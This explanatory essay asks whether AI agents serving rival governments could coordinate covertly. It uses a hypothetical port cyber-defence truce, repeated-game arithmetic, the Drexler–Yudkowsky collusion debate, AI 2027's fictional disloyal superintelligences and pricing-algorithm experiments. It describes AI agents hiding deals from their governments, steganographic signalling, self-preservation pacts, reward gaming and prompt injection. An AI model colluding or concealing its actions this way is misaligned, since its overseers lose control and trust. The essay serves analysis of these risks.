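# Could AI systems serving rival governments coordinate without their governments' knowledge?

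## What would count as coordination without the governments' knowledge, and where could it happen?

Unauthorised coordination happens when AI systems adjust their actions to each other without orders or approval from the people or institutions they work for. Rival governments are using AI in intelligence, cyber operations and military planning, and some of these systems will eventually interact. There is no public record of two rival states' systems cooperating without their governments' knowledge, so we have to use a hypothetical case to show what it would involve.

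Two rival states have each placed a cyber-defence agent in the computer network of a large port. Both states ship through the port, and both have told their agents to protect their own cargo records and remove intruders. Each agent treats the other as an intruder, and for three weeks they delete each other's tools and lock each other's accounts. Then, within a day, both stop. The cargo records stay safe and the daily reports to both governments look normal, but neither government ordered a truce.

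A principal is the person, company or government that an AI system acts for, so each government here is a principal. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to write text and computer commands. Such a model often writes out its reasoning step by step before acting. An investigator would look first at this reasoning trace, also known as the chain of thought, which might or might not mention leaving the other agent alone.

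The truce is a Nash equilibrium if neither agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the other keeps its strategy fixed. If the agents' payoffs are u and v, the pair of strategies (s\*, t\*) is an equilibrium when u(s\*, t\*) ≥ u(s, t\*) for every alternative s, and v(s\*, t\*) ≥ v(s\*, t) for every alternative t. Suppose each agent scores 3 a day if both hold back and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker scores 4 and its victim 0. The truce is then not an equilibrium of a single day's play, because either agent could raise its score from 3 to 4 by attacking. To last, it would need something more, such as the prospect of retaliation the next day. Now suppose that every attack also exposes the attacker's tools, which lowers its score by 2. A lone attacker then scores 2, and two attackers score −1 each. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, so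 the truce would involve no coordination.

Whether a government has approved coordination can also be unclear. A government that told its agent to protect the records "at the lowest risk of discovery" approved a goal that a truce serves, but never considered the truce itself. It makes sense to count such a truce as unauthorised until the government has learned of it and accepted it, since otherwise any vague order would authorise almost anything. Unauthorised coordination isn't necessarily harmful, and the truce may suit both states very well. The narrower term "collusion" means unauthorised coordination that works against the interests of at least one principal or of third parties. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, while noting that the word usually implies secrecy and a victim.

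### Four things that look alike from outside

From either capital, the sudden quiet in the port network would look much the same under four quite different explanations.

| | What passes between the systems | How it would end the fighting in the port |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated behaviour | Nothing. The systems act alike because they share training, data or instructions | Both models have learned that long fights in a live network are reckless, and both give up at about the same point |
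| Tacit cooperation | Actions only. Each system watches the other's moves and answers them | One agent skips an attack, the other skips its reply, and each would resume if the other did |
| Covert communication | Hidden messages | One agent places a signal in file names or in the timing of its traffic, and the other reads it |
| Explicit bargain | Offers and terms, in the open or hidden | The agents settle that one keeps the mail server and the other the cargo database |

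Correlated behaviour falls outside the definition of unauthorised coordination, because neither system responds to the other. In principle, a partner-swap test can identify it by replacing one system's counterpart and checking whether that system's behaviour changes. In practice, similar conduct is easy to misread. Hammond and colleagues observe that two systems' decisions can become correlated only if information has passed between whatever determines them, but that this can happen through a common cause as well as a message. They also doubt that the usual distinction between explicit and tacit collusion, which depends on whether the parties communicate, will hold for systems whose communication looks nothing like ours. For example, an agent that pauses for exactly eleven seconds before each probe may be making a move, sending a message or showing a quirk of its software.

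The categories also overlap. Covert communication between language models would probably rely on steganography, which hides a message inside text or data that looks ordinary to an observer. Models could strike a bargain this way, but they could also do it in plain English in a log that nobody reads. A borderline case is an agent that holds back because it believes its opponent is a near-copy of itself and will therefore choose as it does. The agent doesn't respond to its opponent's moves or read any messages, but a partner-swap test would still detect this behavior if the agent knew about the swap.

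Neither correlated behaviour nor tacit cooperation requires the systems to have goals that their principals did not give them. An agent whose only goal is to keep the cargo records safe can learn by trial and error that restraint serves that goal. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about trading and pricing systems, which may learn to collude because collusion is profitable, whatever their developers intended, and which may be too simple to be described as having intentions. It is less clear whether covert communication requires such goals. Concealment suggests that a system has an agenda of its own, but training could also produce concealment in a system without one, if the training penalised visible contact with the other side and rewarded results that contact improves.

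Two agents may trade concessions that leave both governments better off, which is what governments employ diplomats to do. But the agents would need aims of their own to strike a bargain that benefits only themselves and leaves their governments worse off, such as a promise to help each other stay switched on. So a government that discovered the truce in the port could not conclude from the truce alone that its agent had turned disloyal. It would need to know what the agents exchanged and who gained.

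### Where rival systems can meet

Rival agents have the most contact in cyber operations. An agent in a contested network can see the other's log-ins, the files it writes, the timing of its probes and the speed of its reactions, and both agents can write to the same disks. Any of the four explanations could apply here. An agent normally cannot see the other's instructions, its reasoning trace, or even who it works for, so it might spare a rival state's agent after mistaking it for a harmless maintenance tool.

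In an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva describe nearly the opposite of the truce. Two states deploy offensive and defensive agents. The attacker learns that more aggressive attacks get it in faster, the defender learns that active defence works better than passive defence, and both keep escalating. The set-up alone doesn't rule out either outcome. The researchers also warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. One state could order its agent to use prompt injection to make the other state's agent stand down. The result would look like a truce from outside, but it would be an ordinary attack ordered by a government.

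Autonomous weapons and sensors exchange no text. A drone or an unmanned submarine can observe another's position, speed and heading, its radar or sonar emissions, and whether it fires, though these observations are noisy and incomplete. They are enough for tacit cooperation, such as keeping a distance or switching off a targeting radar when the other side does, but a poor basis for anything that needs words. Humans may also supervise these systems the least. In a 2024 paper, researchers at a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, described how they had shrunk an image-processing model to fit on drones, so that the drones could keep analysing video and supporting targeting decisions when communications were cut. Reuters reporters found the paper during an investigation, which AsiaOne published as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence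 systems* (2026).

AI systems that advise rival leaders in a crisis may never communicate directly. Each receives information about the other only through what the other government does and declares, after humans on both sides have filtered it. This leaves little room for quick tacit exchanges, so correlated behaviour is more likely. If similar models advise both governments and lean the same way, both governments may hold back, or both may escalate, without any contact between the systems. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the PLA's newspaper has warned that AI models bend the facts to suit their users' biases, a habit known as sycophancy. If both leaders were hawkish and both systems flattered them, the two governments would take a similarly hard line without anyone having coordinated it.

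Treaty negotiation would give the systems the most room to communicate, since drafts, counter-offers and comments are all language and each side has to read what the other sends. Each system would see the other's text but not its instructions or fallback position. The systems could strike an explicit bargain beyond what either government had allowed, and officials could miss it if none of them read the whole exchange. There is no public example of a government leaving an AI system to bargain alone with a rival's, but Hammond and colleagues list negotiation in high-stakes military decisions among the things future systems might do.

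In markets, state investment funds and state-owned oil or grain traders from rival countries may take opposite sides of the same trades. A trading system receives prices, volumes and orders, often without names, so it may react to a rival state's system without detecting that it exists. Coordination through the open web would be slower and harder to monitor. An agent can post a document or a piece of code that another agent finds weeks later, and some of what it posts may enter the training data of later models in both countries.

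### What the American and Chinese governments use

Most of the AI that the US military openly uses helps humans with office work and analysis. Its main portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026, for a workforce of about three million soldiers and civilians. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to a senior official, 1.7 million people had used the portal by September, about half a million of them nearly every day, and that staff had built 100,000 agents with it earlier in the year. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher official figure from the same week in September. The Pentagon also intends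 to put the leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

Independent action is newer and much more limited. Army Cyber Command has trained agents to do the jobs in a cyber protection team, tested them in an isolated environment, and then let them into the Army's own network, where human operators check their work and retrain them. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that no agent had strayed yet and that the command would "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The Army was also about to choose two companies to build a wider set of agents for network defence, the kind of system in the port.

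ECHOTRIBBLE is a planned Army programme for attack agents that would move through an adversary's systems by themselves and "neutralize" targets there. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes the programme based on documents that the command had circulated to possible contractors, and nothing shows that it is in use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its planners were still setting deadlines for putting it together in December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

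The public evidence on China mostly shows what its military wants to buy. How far it has deployed AI in its weapons is a state secret, as Reuters noted in a review of patents and tenders. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, reviews thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and finds demand for decision support, better sensors and ways to merge data from many sources. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also describes drone swarms, still in development, that would find targets and coordinate attacks by themselves.

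IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises more recent notices, which two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November. In May the PLA asked for four Chinese model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax) to run without internet access and help develop software and agents. In July it asked for a DeepSeek model to support "intelligent attack" in a cyber range, a network built for practice. The committees identified no live operation using DeepSeek. However, Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* says the PLA probably uses DeepSeek's models for intelligence work, based on a contractor's claim to have supplied one.

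Chinese doctrine still reserves decisions for people. The PLA's newspaper has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the PLA may no longer be able to keep that promise. In the summer, a Chinese major general argued in the country's leading defence journal for using AI to automate decisions in real time. Сизов (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, a Ukrainian report that links to Bloomberg's coverage, quotes the general's article and mentions that American forces used AI to help plan their air campaign against Iran.

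The clearest case of an AI agent acting independently against another party is a cyberattack described in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026). Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, assessed with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI to carry out the attack largely autonomously, with minimal human oversight. The agent had no known counterpart working for the other side. The port case would require both states to have agents acting alone in the same contested network, and the public record does not yet show this.

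### How closely related the models are

Agents serving rival governments may have learned some of the same habits from their training data before either government used them. Developers in both countries start from much the same public web pages, scientific papers and open-source code, although few publish a full account of what they train on.

Open-weight models can link rival governments' systems more closely. Their developers release the weights, the numerical values learned in training, so anyone can run and adapt the models on their own machines. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is one of the model families that the PLA wants for its isolated networks. The American company Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support. Related models are therefore in use in American business and wanted by the Chinese military,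 though that is still short of both militaries using them. But suppliers can sell a product under their own name with someone else's model inside, and the House committees want a standard that would let buyers find out. Without one, a government might not know that its agent and its rival's are built on related models.

In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs. The Reuters investigation of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found military-linked researchers distilling models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Members of a PLA intelligence and cyber unit did not want to show classified code to a foreign model, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that would run inside Chinese military networks. In April 2026 the White House alleged distillation on an industrial scale, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens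 Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. China rejects the accusation, and the start-up Moonshot denies having built its Kimi K3 model that way. Companies and laboratories also commonly distil their own models to make them smaller, so the word "distillation" in a Chinese paper does not prove that the researchers used an American model.

How much of the original's character a distilled model inherits must depend on what its makers copied. Summaries of code would pass on little beyond a way of describing code. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group that analysed over 60 of the papers, believes that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models. Those would presumably pass on more. Anthropic warns that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards, in which case two related agents could reason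 similarly about how to break into a server but differ on whether to stop.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another, which would help them reach a tacit truce in the port case. A shared base model could also produce what looks like a truce without any coordination, because similar systems under similar orders may both give up on the same day without either having noticed the other.

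## Why would systems on opposing sides cooperate at all?

The truce in the port fails if the agents play for only one day, but it can hold over many days if an attack today lowers the attacker's later scores enough. Raising the port's score for attacking alone from 4 to 5 makes the truce harder to keep. In each round, an agent now scores T = 5 if it attacks alone, R = 3 if both hold back, P = 1 if both attack, and 0 if it holds back while the other attacks. Game theorists call a game with scores in this order a prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, each agent scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both hold back than if they both attack.

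### When restraint pays

Suppose each agent holds back until the other attacks, then attacks in every later round. Later scores count for less, so each score is multiplied by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, for every round of delay. The discount factor can also represent the chance of another round, since an agent that may lose its access tomorrow has less to fear from retaliation.

If both agents hold back for good, each collects

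3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

An agent that attacks now scores 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Restraint is at least as good as attacking when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. The general condition is d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The threat is credible because once both agents are attacking, an agent that stops alone scores 0 instead of 1. The condition is not very demanding, since if d is the chance of another round, a d of 0.5 means the agents meet only twice on average. Soldiers in opposing trenches and, more recently, pricing programs have kept up roughly this kind of restraint without exchanging messages.

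Restraint is harder to sustain if the victim is slow to notice an attack. An attacker that goes undetected for k rounds scores 5 in each of them before retaliation begins, so restraint scores at least as well only if dᵏ ≥ 0.5. With k = 3, d has to reach about 0.79, and with k = 30, about 0.98. This matters a great deal in cyber operations, where an intruder can copy files unnoticed for weeks, while the victim notices a deleted tool or a locked account at once. A truce between cyber agents would therefore most easily cover deletions and lockouts, and a government that saw the deletions stop could still be losing data.

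False alarms also make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose that in each round there is a chance e that a third party's intrusion looks like a breach and sets off the retaliation. The condition becomes d(1 − e) ≥ 0.5, so a false alarm in one round in ten raises the required d to about 0.56. Real agents might use a milder punishment than permanent war, which would let them recover from mistakes but also deter less.

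The possibility of a decisive first strike does far more damage to the truce, because retaliation deters an attack only if the victim can still retaliate. Let q be the chance that a strike disables the other agent for good, after which the attacker scores 5 in every round. Restraint then requires d(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. At q = 0.25 the agents need a discount factor d of at least 0.67, and at q = 0.5 no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Each agent also has to worry that the other has made the same calculation. Tacit cooperation is therefore much more plausible where both sides can survive a strike, as in long contests over a network, than where one side could quickly disable the other's command system.

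The result also fails if both agents know which round is last. Suppose they know that a software update will replace them after round 100. Neither can be punished for attacking in round 100, so both attack then. Holding back in round 99 therefore gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends this logic for perfectly rational and well-informed players, but stresses that it implies little about ordinary, imperfect ones. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that laboratory subjects learn to cooperate conditionally until some threshold round, and that the first attack comes earlier as they gain experience. An AI agent could have more practice than any of these subjects, so it might attack even earlier. But if its replacement is the same model with the same memory, round 100 may not be the last round.

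Restraint may not happen even when it can be worthwhile, because two agents that always attack are also in equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played such games for money. By the seventh game, 49 percent of players opened with cooperation when the scores and the discount factor allowed it to last, compared with 14 percent when they did not. A stricter threshold, which assumes that a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to attack only in retaliation or to attack always, predicted behaviour better. With the scores above, it raises the required d from 0.5 to 0.6. Even when games met this threshold, more than a third of players opened the fifteenth game with an attack.

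The first formula leaves out how much a player loses by being the only one to hold back, which turned out to matter a lot. In one set of games, d was 0.75, well above the minimum for lasting cooperation, but a lone cooperator lost eight times what mutual cooperation would have gained, and very few people cooperated. If AI agents weigh risk as these players did, truces are less likely in military settings, where a side that holds back alone may lose far more than a truce could have given it. Talking beforehand may help. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a separate threshold for players who can communicate first and finds that it helps predict cooperation in experiments. All of these players were human, though, and none was acting for a government.

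### Whose payoffs are they?

The arithmetic is the same whether the scores measure what the state wants or what the agent's training has led it to pursue. If they measure what the state wants, an agent that shows restraint may be serving its government well, because the government in the port gets 3 a day from the truce and would get 1 from continued fighting.

An agent will cooperate against its government only if its aims differ from the government's. Suppose the government also minds that its rival reads its shipping manifests during the truce, and so values the truce at 0, while the agent's score stays at 3. The government now prefers fighting to the truce, but the agent will still keep the truce because the derivation depends only on the agent's score.

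The simplest source of such a gap is a badly specified objective. Officials score the agent on intact records and quiet logs because those are easy to count, but they don't score it on the manifests, so the agent does only what they measure. Rewriting the objective should end the truce, or at least remove the agent's reason for it.

Reward-seeking learned in training is harder to correct. A model can learn to pursue whatever raised its score in training instead of what the score was meant to measure. If training rewarded an agent for each hostile tool it removed, two such agents on opposing sides could both do well by repeatedly leaving easily made tools where the other would find them. Neither would need any loyalty to the other, and both governments would think their agent was fighting hard and succeeding.

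The third source is a goal that nobody assigned but both systems have, such as staying switched on, perhaps because their training was similar. Sharing such a goal doesn't automatically make them allies, since two systems that both want more computing power would compete for it. Each system has to be able to advance the other's goal and expect help in return, so cooperation again depends on the discount factor and the chance of detecting a cheat.

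### Settling on the same truce

Two agents that would both gain from a truce still have to settle on the same one. They could leave each other's home servers alone, divide the port according to who owns the ships, or fight only at night. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how people solve this problem without talking. In 1960 he reported asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place or time. Most picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. Neither choice is better in itself, but each is a focal point, an option that stands out to both parties and that each expects to stand out to the other.

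Language models trained on much the same text probably find many of the same options obvious, including lines that human writers have long treated as special, such as hospitals, national borders and round numbers. This helps two models coordinate only to the extent that they divide up the situation in the same way. If one agent sorts the network by who owns each server and the other sorts it by what the data are for, each can keep to its own line but see the other cross it, and both would then retaliate. A focal point also gives the agents no reason to stay behind the line once they have found it, so it cannot replace the threat of retaliation.

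Near-copies might cooperate without that threat. If each expects the other to choose as it does, each expects either mutual restraint or mutual attack, and mutual restraint is better. This reasoning can work even if the match is imperfect. Let p be the chance that the other agent makes the same choice. Holding back has an expected score of 3p, and attacking has an expected score of p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Holding back therefore scores higher when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71, even in a single round.

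Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this argument is sound. It belongs to evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about what else is true. The objection comes from causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about. The agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice, and attacking scores more whatever the copy does, so on this view the agent should attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that both views still have committed defenders. What a model will do therefore depends on which argument its training favoured.

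Training a model against copies of itself can make it more likely to attack. Suppose developers run a model many times in a one-round game, pair the runs with each other, and reinforce those that score above average. The runs that attack score at least as well as the group average, and those that hold back score no better than it, so training strengthens attacking. After researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, in this way, it was over three times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked. The games were artificial, and the researchers designed the training to produce this effect. Still, agents built on the same base model could be less likely to cooperate if that model had learned to attack its copies.

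The copy argument is weaker when the models differ, because a match is less likely and the agent also has to know what it is facing. Suppose an agent accepts the evidential argument but is unsure whether its opponent is a copy that will always match it or a stranger that chooses independently. With the port's scores, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance of facing a copy is above a threshold, which falls between a third and a half depending on how peaceful it expects strangers to be. An agent in a contested network usually cannot tell which model it is fighting. Even if it could, the other government may have retrained that model or given it instructions that change how it weighs a fight.

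### Would cleverer systems always find a way?

The best-known dispute about collusion between AI systems concerned systems used by a single developer, not by rival states. In 2022 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that a developer could safely use several very capable systems it didn't trust by having them check each other's answers. Many researchers had dismissed the idea because they thought superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. Drexler replied that nobody had given an explicit argument for this, and that collusion depends on conditions a designer can change, of which he listed six.

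| Condition | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Two rival agents in the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Two |
| One system refuses | The rest can carry on | The whole scheme fails | The truce ends |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Opposed orders, possibly related models |
| Communication | Free contact between any two | A few narrow channels | Shared disks and visible traffic |
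| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with little visible | Repeated for weeks, partly visible |
| Knowledge of all this | Shared | Missing | Patchy |

Drexler argued that good engineering already favours the conditions that make collusion harder. A developer who wants reliable answers will use varied systems, have some systems criticise what others propose, limit which systems can communicate, and give each one only the information its task requires. He claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. Critics doubted that anyone could limit contact between models that work over the internet, and pointed out that copies of one model have little reason to betray each other. For copies, Drexler proposed treating several of them as a single source of information, denying them a shared clock, and rerunning them from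 saved states to check whether their accounts stay consistent.

Much of this reassurance does not apply to rival states. Drexler assumed that one designer controls the whole arrangement, but at the port each government controls only its own agent and has no say over the other's memory, training or channels. The agents' contact is also repeated and partly visible, and the threat of retaliation depends on both conditions. A government could still take some measures alone. For instance, it could wipe its agent's memory between sessions, which would turn a long relationship into a series of first meetings, but the agent would also forget everything it had learned about the intruder's habits.

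Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, gave the standard reply. He argued that if twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, it is arrogant to expect that people can make them choose betrayal. The systems might cooperate by a method that no human has thought of, or they might simply work out how the others are likely to behave and cooperate if the chances look good enough. Yudkowsky did not claim to have proved this, and he accepted that weaker systems could be kept from cooperating, but he asked what use those would be once someone built stronger ones. Drexler thought the weaker systems could help to design and build defences in time.

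Yudkowsky's reply depends first on there being an outcome that both systems prefer to fighting. There often is one, because fighting harms both sides, but there is none if one side can gain only what the other loses, however intelligent the systems are. If such an outcome exists, a system far short of superhuman could find it. Trusting the other system to keep to it is harder. Greater intelligence would help a system notice a breach sooner, so a truce could hold even if the systems gave less weight to the future. It would also help a system hide its own breach, or plan a strike that leaves nobody able to retaliate. Yudkowsky's argument does not show that detection would improve faster than deception.

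Yudkowsky also thought that systems built to catch each other's lies were especially dangerous, because the job requires them to think about minds and deception. He preferred a narrow system that never considers other minds, with an alarm in case it starts. A military cyber agent has to consider other minds, because its job is to predict and deceive an adversary. The same skill would help it judge whether that adversary would keep a truce.

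A stronger claim, made later on a forum, is that systems with aims hostile to humans and to each other would still ally against humans. The argument is partly that better reasoners think increasingly alike, so each could predict the others and join a conspiracy they never discussed. Good reasoners should converge on the facts, but the copy argument works only if they converge on what to do, and two excellent reasoners with different aims may choose differently. Each would also have to think that the others accept the evidential argument.

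In the forum argument, the systems could also bind themselves to a deal by reading each other's code or by building a joint successor whose aims combine their own. In principle this solves the problem of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Peter Danielson's work on game-playing programs that can read and run each other, some of which cooperate reliably with their own kind. The outcome depends heavily on the pairing, however, and a program built to copy its opponent's move may never reach a decision against one built to do the opposite. Rival states' systems face a more basic difficulty, because each government closely guards its model's code and weights, and the other side's system could read them only if they were stolen.

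The most practical argument is that powerful parties that dislike each other can still communicate faster and in more detail with each other than a weaker party can with either of them, so they settle matters without it. In the forum argument, humans are like a tribe that tries to play two industrial nations against each other while the nations quietly bargain without it. A critic answered that colonial powers fought each other constantly, and that some peoples fared much better than others depending on which side they joined. Systems whose aims partly match those of humans might similarly side with humans.

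In the port, the agents may exchange thousands of moves between two daily reports, so they can communicate with each other much faster than with their governments. But each move conveys little and is ambiguous, whereas each government can write to its agent in plain language, inspect its logs and switch it off. The agents would have the overall advantage if they were allowed to bargain in full sentences while their governments read only the summaries.

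### Two stories about a stolen treaty

The best-known fictional case of such bargaining is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), in which an American and a Chinese superintelligence use a peace treaty for their own ends. In the darker of its two endings, neither system is loyal to its country, and although their aims differ, they agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own military that the other side is building terrible weapons. After a frightening arms build-up, the two systems propose a treaty that will replace both of them with a joint successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it inherits the aims of the two systems that made it. It waits until 2030, then kills nearly everyone.

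In the other ending, only the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is disloyal. The American system suspects this, and American diplomats warn Beijing and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. Chinese leaders think the offer is a trick and refuse. DeepCent-2 then contacts the American system in a deniable way, perhaps through hints in its public writing, and offers to betray its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The American system bargains with it and reports the whole conversation to the White House, and American leaders approve the deal. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

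In both endings of the scenario, the two systems design chips that can run only Consensus-1 and have it enforce their secret deal along with the public one, so they need neither trust nor the threat of later retaliation. For this to work, both governments must let AI systems steer the talks and depend on the same systems to check the result. The two systems must also be able to confirm that Consensus-1 will keep to the deal, even though they do not trust each other. Systems that cannot communicate coordinate less well in the scenario. When researchers isolate copies of an earlier model and question them separately, the copies all give the same simple excuse but contradict each other on the details. The episode is fictional, but it is a reasonable illustration of focal points, which can help systems settle on a simple answer without communicating but not on its details.

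A 2026 follow-up, produced with the same group, adds more competitors. Three American companies are nearly level, and a disloyal American model, fearing shutdown, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In China, the copy joins forces with a Chinese model that is also disloyal. Each would like to betray the other eventually, but neither can seize power alone, so they cooperate for as long as they need each other. Later they threaten a third system, which is loyal to the United States, with a war that would include biological weapons. The three agree to divide up space, and the Chinese model gets half while the other two get a quarter each. The loyal system tells the White House everything, but the others hide the deal from the governments that host them. Here too a new AI called Consensus-1 enforces the bargain, although this time its makers are not entirely sure they gave it the right aims.

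Neither scenario is evidence that such a thing will happen. Kokotajlo and his co-writers describe much of *AI 2027* as guesswork, and both scenarios assume superhuman systems with goals chosen to suit the plot. The second scenario's similar ending does not support the first, because its main writer returned to the idea from *AI 2027* after trying versions with no joint successor or a more benign one and finding problems with both. The writer was unsure whether the resemblance revealed something real or only a lack of imagination.

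## What do pricing algorithms show about cooperation without communication?

The best evidence that programs can cooperate without exchanging messages comes from pricing. Many sellers now let software set their prices, and each program can track what competitors charge. If the programs keep prices high by responding to each other's prices, economists call it tacit collusion. It benefits the sellers at their customers' expense, and it can happen without the sellers' owners knowing.

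### The standard experiment

Most of the research uses nearly the same simulated market, in which each seller is a computer program. In each round, every program sets a price without knowing what the others will charge. A formula then determines how many customers buy from each seller and how many buy nothing. Each program receives all the prices, along with its own sales and profit, before the next round. The programs exchange no information except their prices, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

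If seller i charges pᵢ, its share of the customers is

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)),

where the sum covers all the sellers and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the seller's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. A seller that undercuts the others takes many of their customers but not all of them, because the products differ slightly.

Researchers compare the sellers' profits with two benchmarks. The competitive profit is what sellers earn in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The cartel profit is what they would earn if one owner set all the prices to maximise the total. The profit gain measures how far the sellers have moved from competition towards a cartel:

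profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calculates both benchmarks for a market of four sellers. Each seller earns 0.0815 at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.2011 at the cartel price of 2.05. If each seller earns 0.17, the profit gain is (0.17 − 0.0815)/(0.2011 − 0.0815), or 0.74. The measure can mislead when prices rise above the cartel price. If all four sellers charge 3.00, so many customers leave that each seller earns only about 0.034. The profit gain is then −0.40, even though the remaining customers pay far more than a cartel would charge.

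These sellers face the same temptation as the agents in the port. A seller that drops its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the cartel price earns 0.34 instead of 0.20, and leaves each of the others with 0.08. If everyone then competes permanently, keeping to the cartel price pays only when the discount factor d is at least (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54.

### Learning by trial and error

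Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two sellers into this market and had each use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round, which left 225 possible pairs of past prices. It kept a table with an estimated value for each of its 15 prices after each of those pairs, 3,375 entries in all, and updated one entry after every round:

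new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (profit + d × best value available next round).

Here a controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and d is again the discount factor, which the researchers set at 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random, then gradually experimented less and relied more on the table.

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. It was 0.85 in the combination they studied most closely. With three sellers it fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56. Large differences between the sellers lowered the profit gain less than economists usually expect. When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, the gain was still 0.71, and the seller with the higher costs took more than its share of the extra profit.

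With mid-range settings, though, the programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its prices once an hour. Prices began to rise well before the end, but few firms could let a program experiment with real customers for even a small part of that time. A firm could train the program in a simulation instead, but it would then learn to deal with a simulated competitor rather than the real one.

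### Reciprocity or poor learning?

Sellers may keep prices high because they have not discovered that undercutting would earn them more, so high prices alone do not prove cooperation. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs held back output, which keeps prices high, and held back even more when they had no memory of earlier rounds. Retaliation cannot explain this result, because a program with no memory cannot punish a rival for what it did earlier.

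*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports another case, in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. The researchers paired two copies of UCB, a learning method that uses only its own past profits. After ten million rounds, the copies still charged close to the highest price allowed. Anyone looking only at the prices would suspect a cartel, but neither program took the other's price into account. The researchers also tested six other methods in every possible pairing, and 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB ended close to the competitive price. High prices therefore depend a good deal on how a program learns.

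The difference matters because if two sellers keep prices high only because they failed to learn, a competent newcomer could undercut them and keep the profit. If retaliation is holding prices up, it would soon make undercutting unprofitable. Likewise, if two agents in the port stopped fighting because both had learned badly, either government could end the truce by training a better agent. An agent that has learned to retaliate gives its opponent a reason to keep the truce.

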